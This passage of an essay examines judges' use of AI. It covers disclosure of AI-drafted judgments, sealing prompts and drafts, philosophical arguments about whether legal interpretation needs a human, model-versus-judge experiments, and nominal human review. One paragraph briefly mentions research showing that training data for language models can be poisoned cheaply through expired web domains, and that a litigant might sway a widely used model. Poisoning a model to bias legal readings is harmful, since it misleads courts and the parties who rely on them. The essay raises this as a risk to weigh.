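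A general notice on the court's website is the middle option. It might say that the judges use a named tool to summarise papers and edit text, that they read the evidence themselves and that they don't ask the tool who should win. The court writes the notice once, and it doesn't attach a stigma to any single judgment. The federal guidance encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools, and a court that has done so could publish the list. But our landlord would learn from the notice only that a model may have summarised his evidence, not whether one did. The notice will also be wrong as soon as a judge starts using a different tool.

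The fullest statement about AI use in a judgment itself comes from a British tax tribunal. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall decided a dispute about the disclosure of documents. He wrote that he had used AI, a version of Microsoft's Copilot available to judges on their secure system, to summarise the papers. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, had satisfied himself that they were accurate, and had not used the tool for legal research. He thought the case suited the tool because it raised a self-contained procedural question, both sides had put their whole positions in writing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He ended by saying that he was the decision-maker and was responsible for the text.

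This disclosure is useful because it is specific. Each side knows that a model summarised its submissions and is well placed to notice if the summary in the decision leaves out its best point. A sentence saying only "AI assisted in the preparation of this judgment" would have given them nothing to check. Still, readers have to trust that McNall verified the summaries, and they can't tell from the statement what the model omitted from papers they haven't seen. Judges in a busy court could also start pasting in a standard version of his paragraph without doing what it describes.

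A judge who discloses AI use in a judgment attracts scrutiny that a less candid colleague avoids, so a voluntary system may penalise the judges it should encourage. A rule requiring all judges to disclose would remove that problem, but it would need to name the tasks it covers, not just refer to "AI", because the Northwestern survey suggests that judges differ on what counts as using it.

A general notice is probably best for editing, translation and search, with a specific statement whenever a model has summarised evidence the judge relies on or written part of the facts, law or reasons. In the deposit case, two sentences would be enough: "I read the file and decided the claim before using AI. A tool then drafted paragraphs 4 to 9 from my notes, and I checked them against the documents." The landlord would know which paragraphs to check, and the judge would have to be able to vouch for both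 sentences.

Disclosure inside chambers is less controversial than public disclosure, because the public doesn't have to form a view about it, and it may prevent more errors. Neals's intern had told nobody about using ChatGPT. If staff must mark the passages a model wrote, the judge knows before she signs which ones need a source for every sentence.

### Keeping records without exposing deliberation

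If the landlord suspects that a model decided his case, he can't tell from the finished judgment whether he is right. To be able to answer him, the court needs to keep the judge's dated note of her provisional decision, the instructions and files she gave the tool, the draft it returned, and a list of who checked what. It should also record the tool's name and version, because the same prompt may produce a different draft after an update. With these records, an appeal court could compare the draft with the signed text, as it did in *Crinion*, and check whether the judge had reached her result before she saw the draft.

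Most of these records, however, show the judge's thinking. Courts protect private notes, drafts and conversations with clerks so that judges can try out an idea and abandon it. A chat log reveals more than any of these. Suppose a judge typed "Assume the landlord is lying about the photographs. What follows?" and later decided that he was telling the truth. If the landlord obtained the log, he could use it to allege bias, although the judge was doing what a careful judge should do. If judges expected parties to read their prompts, they would stop testing their views this way, or do it on a private phone, and the court would have no record.

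But with complete secrecy, nobody could answer the question from the Mississippi hearing of whether the false material had affected the result. The only evidence would be the word of the judge whose order was in doubt.

The conflict is easier to resolve if courts publish some records and seal others. The public file can include the name of the tool, the tasks it performed and confirmation that a named person checked the citations, because none of these reveals how the judge weighed the evidence. The note, prompts and drafts can stay sealed. An appeal judge could read them privately if a party pointed to something concrete, such as a nonexistent case or a witness who never testified. That threshold would resemble the one in *Cojocaru*, where the copying had to be convincing evidence and not just grounds for suspicion. If nobody appealed in time, the court could delete the sealed papers, perhaps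 after independent reviewers had audited a small sample with the names removed. This proposal is untested, and deletion has a drawback because some errors surface late, as in *Cousins*, which took more than a year.

In short, repetitive cases, the software would need to create the record automatically by saving the draft and noting which sources the judge opened. A judge who spends five minutes checking a debt claim won't spend another five filling in a log. Courts should also find out what an outside provider keeps, because sealing the court's copy of a prompt achieves little if the provider stores another copy that a party could demand.

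Orders that a court has already issued are different, because they are no longer part of anyone's deliberations. Wingate removed his original because he thought a flawed order would confuse people, including litigants without lawyers who might cite it. That is a fair worry, but printing "withdrawn, do not cite" in large type on every page would have dealt with it. Removal didn't keep the order secret either, since a copy remained on the docket as an exhibit to a motion. Still, the Fifth Circuit relied on the state of Mississippi for a copy and thanked it for supplying one, PJ Media reports. Wingate noted that he knew of no policy on marking a corrected opinion as substantively changed. Courts could easily adopt one that requires the old version to stay on the docket and the new one to carry its true date, list what changed and explain why the result still stands.

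## Why interpretation is said to need a human judge

Some people think a judge should never let a machine interpret the law, even with full records and a careful signature. In the deposit case, somebody has to decide whether six years of fading counts as "ordinary wear", and the phrase doesn't specify a number of years. People who want a human to decide give two kinds of reason. Some make a competence argument, which a good enough model would refute, that models interpret badly because they lack experience, judgment or mercy. Others make a legitimacy argument, that a person must decide however good the model is, so improving the model can't settle their objection.

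A court that keeps AI away from interpretation because the tools are poor should test new tools and be ready to change its mind, but a court that does so on grounds of legitimacy has no reason to test them. The UK judge was thinking of legitimacy when imagining that society might insist on a human decision about taking children into care, even if AI would decide better.

### Open texture, equity and the word "reasonable"

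The philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It obviously covers cars, but lawyers could argue either way about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called this feature of general words open texture. He thought it unavoidable because lawmakers can't foresee every situation. Whoever banned vehicles never decided how much quiet to give up for children in toy cars, so a judge has to make that choice when such a case comes to court.

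Judges have already put such questions to AI. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, mentions a federal appeal judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the court decided the case on other grounds.

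Hart's argument about open texture concerns words, so it applies to human readers as well as machines, though some people take it as proof that machines can't interpret. If the word "landscaping" doesn't settle whether a trampoline counts, there is no hidden answer that a judge would find and a model would miss, and either would have to choose. Whether a machine should make that choice is then a question of legitimacy.

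Aristotle's idea of equity is a better basis for a competence argument. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that laws have to be general, so they will sometimes give the wrong result in a particular case. The judge should then correct the law as the lawmaker would have done if present. His example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding with iron. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring breaks the letter of that law, even though the lawmaker did not have rings in mind.

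To do this, a judge first has to notice that the literal result is wrong, then predict what the lawmaker would have wanted. Researchers can test how well models make this kind of prediction. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) did so with contracts in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real signed agreements, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which the term would matter. Ordinary readers recovered the hidden term about half the time, twice the rate of guessing. Experienced lawyers recovered it 59% of the time. Language models recovered it 88% of the time, working only from the rest of the contract.

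A model could score well by predicting what contracts usually contain. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general patterns in contracts and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. They were right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual, which was still better than any of the human groups.

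The researchers designed the test partly as a reply to critics. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026), no experiment can show that a model's reading is correct, because there is no accessible record of what a legal text means. Hiding a contract term avoids this problem, because the researchers know what the parties wrote. Another critic, Jonathan Choi, argues that models' legal answers depend heavily on the prompt and the choice of model. In the contract tests, however, differently trained models kept giving the same answer to various prompts.

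This is strong evidence against the general claim that models can't interpret. It is weaker evidence about "ordinary wear", because no one can check a model's answer about six years of sunlight against the legislature's own. Parties also leave some gaps in contracts deliberately, putting off a point they couldn't agree on, and Arbel and Hoffman don't claim that a model can fill those. They suggest that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence, which each side can contest and the judge can reject.

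In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, the Finnish scholars Linna and Linna (2025) explain that legislators use words like "reasonable" on purpose, to let courts decide case by case. To apply such words, a judge needs social norms, ethics and common sense that nobody has written down as law. Better retrieval often won't help, because there is no document to retrieve. Linna and Linna also argue that a model assessing evidence may fail to detect that a witness's story is physically unlikely, because it has never lived among people.

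But a judge has lived only one life. She may not have rented a flat since she was a student, and the legal standard isn't what she personally would find reasonable. A model's experience is second-hand, but it comes from the written accounts of a great many tenants and landlords. Researchers could test which does better by asking a cross-section of tenants and landlords what they consider ordinary wear after six years, then seeing whether judges or models predict the answers more accurately. This would show whether lack of lived experience makes models misjudge ordinary expectations. It wouldn't settle what the standard ought to be, since most landlords might accept a practice that the law should stop.

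Linna and Linna also point out that a judge, unlike a scholar, can't leave a question open. If the evidence is too thin, she applies the burden of proof, and the side that had to prove the point loses. To do that, she has to know how unsure she is, and they note that models often express high confidence in wrong answers. This is a weakness in a drafting tool, because a draft may find as fact something the judge should have treated as unproven. However, they didn't test any models, and they expect progress to bring the missing abilities within reach.

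### Following precedent and ignoring sympathy

Both sides cite Posner and Saran's experiment with a war crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while 31 federal judges did the reverse. Law students who decided the same appeal behaved much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, but failed.

The model's behaviour seems a merit if one thinks two defendants who did the same thing should get the same verdict, even if one is charming. Judges take an oath to treat people that way. Lawyers call this strict attention to legal rules formalism. Its critics, the legal realists, reply that judges have always softened rules that would work badly. A Washington Post piece, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result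 shows either how fallible or how wise judges are, and that these might be the same thing.

In a column on the study, the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes Posner and Saran, who lean towards seeing the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. She also quotes their argument that GPT-4o must be the worse judge, since it decided as students do and nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. That doesn't follow, because students would make worse judges overall, knowing less about evidence, procedure and people, but could still be better at following precedent in a short exercise.

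Sympathy is also different from equity. Aristotle's man with the ring deserves mercy because the law wasn't written with conduct like his in mind, and that would be just as true if he were unpleasant. A judge who goes easier on a likeable defendant isn't correcting a defect in the law. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o resisted an irrelevant influence, but not what it would do when applying a rule literally would defeat the rule's purpose. Lon Fuller gave a good example in 1958, asking whether Hart's rule would keep out a Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. An experiment could vary that kind of fact instead of the defendant's charm. It would also need more participants, because 31 judges spread over four versions of a case is only about eight per version.

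In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used newer models and a more routine dispute. They repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann in which 61 US federal judges decided which state's law should govern a claim about a car accident. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the study, describes the design. Some participants sat as a court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat as a court in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took that to mean the state where both drivers lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which side seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions.

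The scores below come from *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade publication Computertrends. Each score is the share of decisions that followed the law as the researchers defined it.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
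| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Guessing at random between the two states would score about 50%. Always choosing the state where the accident happened would also score 50%, because it would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout make it hard to say that AI is formalist by nature, since only some models seem to have been able to follow the law in this exercise.

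The judges' 52% may partly reflect deliberate choices, because South Dakota's standard gives a judge some freedom to choose the other state. Judges followed the law somewhat less often under that standard than under the Wyoming rule, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. But they also failed to apply the Wyoming rule in some cases, and it gives them no such freedom. Sympathy for the parties no longer swayed judges in this second experiment, so the best evidence that they temper the law with such feeling comes from the first, smaller one.

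*Silicon Formalism* strengthens the case for using models on technical questions with a settled answer, but it can't show whether a legal system should want a perfect score. *Faces of Formalism*, an article on legal theory, distinguishes loyalty to the original sources of law from predictable, rule-bound method. People tend to expect the two together, but they can conflict. A judge who studies why a legislature passed a statute may interpret it less predictably than one who applies a simple test, yet more faithfully. GPT-5's consistency is evidence of predictable method, but not of loyalty to the sources of law.

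Ehrlich (2026), a California appeal lawyer and author of *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, thinks AI already does well at accuracy, fidelity to the law, disinterestedness, emotional discipline and speed, but entirely lacks conscience. Conscience here means the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and look for a lawful way round it. Judges do this quietly, for example by finding an ambiguity in a statute or a factual difference from a precedent. When Anthony Kline, a California appeal judge, openly refused to follow a precedent he thought destructive, the state began disciplinary proceedings against him.

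Ehrlich admits that quiet resistance makes results less predictable, depends on which judge hears the case, and hides a value judgment inside what looks like ordinary interpretation, where nobody can debate it. He also assumes that a decision-maker must feel discomfort to do the job, but a court may only need a draft that flags the problem, such as "this reading would punish a man for wearing a ring". Researchers could test how reliably models flag such problems without settling whether the models feel anything. If models did so as often as good judges do, Ehrlich could no longer object that they lack competence, but he could still argue that the person who decides ought to have a conscience.

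### Reasons for a human that don't depend on skill

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges would be undesirable even if they could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide. Their predictions would come from correlations among things such as word patterns in legal texts. In the deposit case, the model might favour the tenant because judgments that mention sunlight and long tenancies usually favour tenants. But the landlord should lose because the paint had reached the end of its life, and he is entitled to a decision made for that reason.

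This objection is partly about legitimacy and partly about how models work. If a future system demonstrably reached its answers by applying the rule to the facts, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's premise would no longer hold. Nobody can observe a human judge's reasoning either. But the objection still counts against a judge who adopts a model's conclusion without having reasons of her own, because then no one has decided the case for the reasons in the judgment. The objection is much weaker if she decided the case herself first.

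The legal scholar Robert Cover began his essay *Violence and the Word* (1986) with the sentence "Legal interpretation takes place in a field of pain and death." A judge's reading of a criminal statute can send a person to prison, whereas a literary critic can misread a poem without harming anybody. Guards and police officers carry out the sentence on the judge's word, and they rely on her having thought about whether it is justified. Even with the order for $2,000, officials will take the money from the landlord's account if he doesn't pay.

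Cover wrote long before language models, but others can use his essay to argue that someone who orders force should understand what it means to suffer it and should have to live with having ordered it. One reply is that people who feel the weight of a decision don't always decide better. Judges have imposed terrible sentences with a heavy heart, and fear of making a mistake can lead to delay. This is a fair point about results, but it doesn't remove the worry that if the judge relies on the draft and the guards rely on the judge, a person could go to prison without anyone having decided that he should. The worry is much stronger for a prison sentence than for a dispute over a deposit, because more force is involved.

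In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a defence of human judgment that would still hold if the technology improved. They predict that arguments about machines' errors will weaken, so they base their own on democratic equality. They argue that people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves, so that a judge looking at a defendant can think that she might have been in the same position. A judge can think this because she, unlike a model, can be arrested, sued or evicted.

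The exchange of places is often theoretical. A well-paid judge is very unlikely to face eviction, and she may understand less about the tenant's life than the phrase suggests. Defendants might also care more about accuracy. Suppose human judges wrongly convict 20 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and a machine would convict ten. The ten people spared would have good reason to prefer the machine, though the lower error rate would hardly comfort the ten still convicted. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would say that equality has value apart from error rates, but they need to explain how many extra wrongful convictions it would justify. Their position is most convincing in close cases, where the evidence and law don't make either answer better. Posner said of such cases in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

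Arguing about an interpretation requires someone who can answer. When a judge gives a reason, she commits herself to it. If she holds that fading after six years is ordinary wear, then makes another tenant pay for the same fading the next month, the lawyers can ask her to explain the difference and an appeal court can criticise her by name. Posner listed several obstacles to AI judges, including that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. He conceded that human judges have a similar problem, which he called the paradox of the official story. Published opinions present decisions as the product of law alone, and models learn from those opinions.

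If judges' stated reasons aren't always their real ones, sincerity doesn't distinguish judges from models. Their duty still does, because a judge has to defend the reasons she gives and stay consistent with them for the rest of her career, whatever first moved her. A court could try to reproduce this duty for software by keeping the same version and checking new answers against old ones, and the software might be more consistent than people are. But a person or institution would still need to take the blame. A judge who has merely approved the text can do that, but she may not be able to explain the decision.

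People also fear that the law would stop developing. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that she said contained a decomposed snail. She hadn't bought the bottle, so she had no contract with anyone. Britain's highest court held, by three votes to two, that a manufacturer could owe her a duty of care, and much of the modern law of negligence grew from that decision. A model trained only on earlier cases would probably have predicted that she would lose. The contract experiment shows a similar bias towards the usual, since the models did far worse when the parties had agreed on something uncommon.

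AI drafting could slow the law's development, though this risk is easy to exaggerate. Two of the five judges in *Donoghue* would also have ruled against Mrs Donoghue, a model can write the argument for changing the law if asked, and most trial judges aren't supposed to change the law anyway. But trial courts supply the disagreements that appeal courts resolve. If a thousand judges accept the same model's reading of "ordinary wear", no rival reading will reach an appeal court, and the next model will be trained on judgments that all agree. Courts can reduce this risk by using several models and keeping some judgments free of AI. Improving a model's accuracy at predicting existing law wouldn't reduce the risk and would probably increase it.

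### The case for a machine judge

The most thorough argument on the other side is Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Volokh, a law professor, thinks people should assess a machine by its output rather than ask whether it really understands. He proposes a contest in which human evaluators compare a program's opinions with those of ordinary judges. He names it after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, Volokh considers it good enough for the job.

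Volokh has the evaluators ask which opinion persuades them, not which is correct, because lawyers don't agree on the correct answer in difficult cases. People also assess human judges by what they write, because they can't inspect a judge's wisdom or compassion. If a program's opinions consistently show what readers take for wisdom, Volokh sees no good reason to reject them just because a program wrote them. He would start with AI as an assistant and test it in arbitration before courts relied on it. Judging opinions by how well they persuade addresses much of the argument about competence, including the claims about equity and conscience, since a program that wrote foolish or heartless opinions would lose the contest.

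Models can now write a polished opinion for whichever side the prompt names, which weakens Volokh's test. If the tenant's draft and the landlord's draft each persuade people who read only that draft, persuasiveness can't show which result is right. To choose between the two drafts, evaluators would also need the record, to see whether either had left out the inspection report, and they would then be deciding the case themselves. The test still works for comparing the general quality of two decision-makers over many cases, but it gives less assurance about any single judgment.

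Inconsistency among human judges is the strongest evidence on his side. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that a Colombian seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. That gap is hard to defend as equity or the healthy development of law. An applicant sent back by the stricter judge wouldn't be consoled to hear that the judge could, in principle, have been in the applicant's position.

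A single model would remove most differences of this kind, but it could also make the same mistake in every case. A court can test a model on thousands of files before using it and, if someone notices a fault, correct it everywhere at once, which it can't do with judges. Harvard Law School's report of a panel discussion quotes a speaker on Google research into planting false information in the material models learn from. She said it can take as little as $60, spent on expired web domains. A litigant who wanted a favourable reading of one phrase might find it easier to influence one widely used model than hundreds of judges.

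Delay matters too, because a right to a human judge is worth little to a tenant who waits three years for one. People who can't wait that long often accept a bad settlement or give up. Cheaper, faster decisions might give them something closer to justice. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, claim that their AI arbitrator performs as well as human ones and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, which is still five times the tenant's deposit. They are selling the product, so their comparison needs independent testing.

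Delay is a good reason to let people choose a machine judge, provided they can still get a human one within a bearable time. Linna and Linna think small consumer disputes over faulty goods would suit automation, with a person checking the result if either side challenges it. But a choice between a model this month and a judge in three years isn't very free, and a government could create that choice by failing to fund its courts. Consent also doesn't help when one party gains from waiting. A landlord who holds the money, for instance, has no reason to agree to a faster judge, whether human or machine.

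These arguments count most against the claim that every decision needs a human judge for its own sake. They count less against the claim that legitimacy requires one when the state may imprison someone or divide a family, or when the court is making new law. Courts that let AI draft judgments but have a judge decide are trying to gain some of AI's speed while keeping a human judge, which works only if the judge's role is more than a formality.

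### Public acceptance of nominal review

In a February 2026 footnote, Judge Edith Jones of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit made two demands of judges who use AI. Quoting a statement by Senator Grassley, she wrote that AI must not replace legal judgment and that the public must not perceive that judges outsource their judgment to it, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges' AI Use* (2026). There is now evidence that a court might meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

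Earlier research had found that people consider machine decisions less fair than human ones. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether adding a human reviewer would close this gap. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Overall, adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny.

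The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives but only partly among Black liberals. A court that relied on the average would miss that Black liberals still saw a difference. It isn't clear why they did, but possible explanations include their experience of the justice system and their general attitudes to technology.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. A court can't use public acceptance as proof that its judges are really reviewing drafts, because people may accept skimmed judgments as readily as properly reviewed ones. Suppose judges review 30 of every 100 drafts properly and skim the other 70, and the public accepts 80% of the judgments in each group. Of the 80 accepted judgments, 24 were properly reviewed. That is 30%, the same share as among all 100 drafts, so knowing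 that people accept a judgment doesn't help the court tell how carefully the judge read it.

Real litigants usually see only a signature, so they have even less information than the participants, who had a description of the procedure. The experiments dealt with recommendations, and people might respond differently to a full draft with fluent reasons. But unless drafts made the public much better at detecting a careless reviewer, which seems unlikely, courts will have to examine the review itself.

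Acceptance still matters because losing parties are more likely to obey a decision they regard as fair, and an accurate system that nobody trusts won't settle many disputes. The danger is that a court gets the same trust whether a judge reviews a draft for two minutes or two hours, so public opinion gives it no incentive to spend the extra time.

### What "ultimate epistemic control" would require

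Akdemir and colleagues, a group of scholars in Singapore and Melbourne, have proposed terms on which AI models might contribute to judicial opinions. Under their proposal, which they call "simulated judgments", AI would go beyond administration and ordinary legal research and help produce the opinion, while the human judge would keep "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility for the decision.

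The word "epistemic" makes this more demanding than most official rules. A judge who can refuse to sign has the final say, but so did the reviewers in the fairness experiments who barely looked at the recommendation. To have epistemic control, she should at least know from the evidence and the law why the result is right, so that the draft isn't her only reason for believing it. One way to check would be to take the draft away and have her explain which facts decided the case, what rule she applied and why the losing side's best argument failed. If she can't explain why six years of fading differs from six months, she doesn't control the reasoning, even though she decides whether to sign.

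The judge also has to know where the law leaves her a choice. A draft might state that fading "is" ordinary wear, as if that were settled, when a stricter reading was available. The same could happen with the creditor's text message and "written acknowledgement". A judge who approves such a sentence has made a choice without noticing it. The tool should therefore mark each point where the sources allow more than one reading and set out the alternatives, and she should choose between them herself. This would meet the concern that Hart's open texture does raise, that someone with authority should decide when the wording leaves a question open.

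Control of this kind takes time. The Los Angeles staff who review default judgments would have to read nearly 14 pages a minute to get through every page in the time they have. At that speed, a reviewer with a good checklist may be able to confirm a date or a sum, but nobody could weigh two accounts of a phone call. If a court adopted simulated judgments for contested cases and then set targets based on drafting speed, epistemic control would be impossible, whatever its rules required. The targets would also have to leave the judge time to write a replacement when she disagrees with the draft.

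A judge doesn't need to understand the mathematics of the model, but she does need to know what it tends to get wrong, and no judge can find all of this out alone. If a supplier's update made a model slightly stricter about what counts as reasonable, each judge would see only a few drafts, and they would seem normal. The court as a whole could detect the change by running the same closed cases through the old and new versions. A judge therefore needs her court's help with part of what Akdemir and colleagues assign to her.

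A practice in California could be used to test AI drafts in public. Ehrlich describes an appeal court division in Riverside that sends the parties a tentative opinion in every case, a month or two before they argue it. In his experience, the judges sometimes discuss the text as if none of them had written it, probably because a staff lawyer did. He imagines a court openly presenting an AI draft in the same way and asking counsel what is wrong with it. The parties can challenge the reasoning in a tentative opinion, whereas a draft sent out just before publication is meant only for correcting obvious mistakes.

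Such a hearing could also entrench the draft, since the parties would be arguing against a result already written. The share of tentative opinions that change afterwards would be hard to interpret, because a low share could mean that the drafts were good or that the judges didn't listen. The judges' responses when counsel points to a reading the draft didn't consider would be more informative. A judge with epistemic control should be able to say what difference that reading makes, or that she needs to think about it, without asking the tool for a reply.
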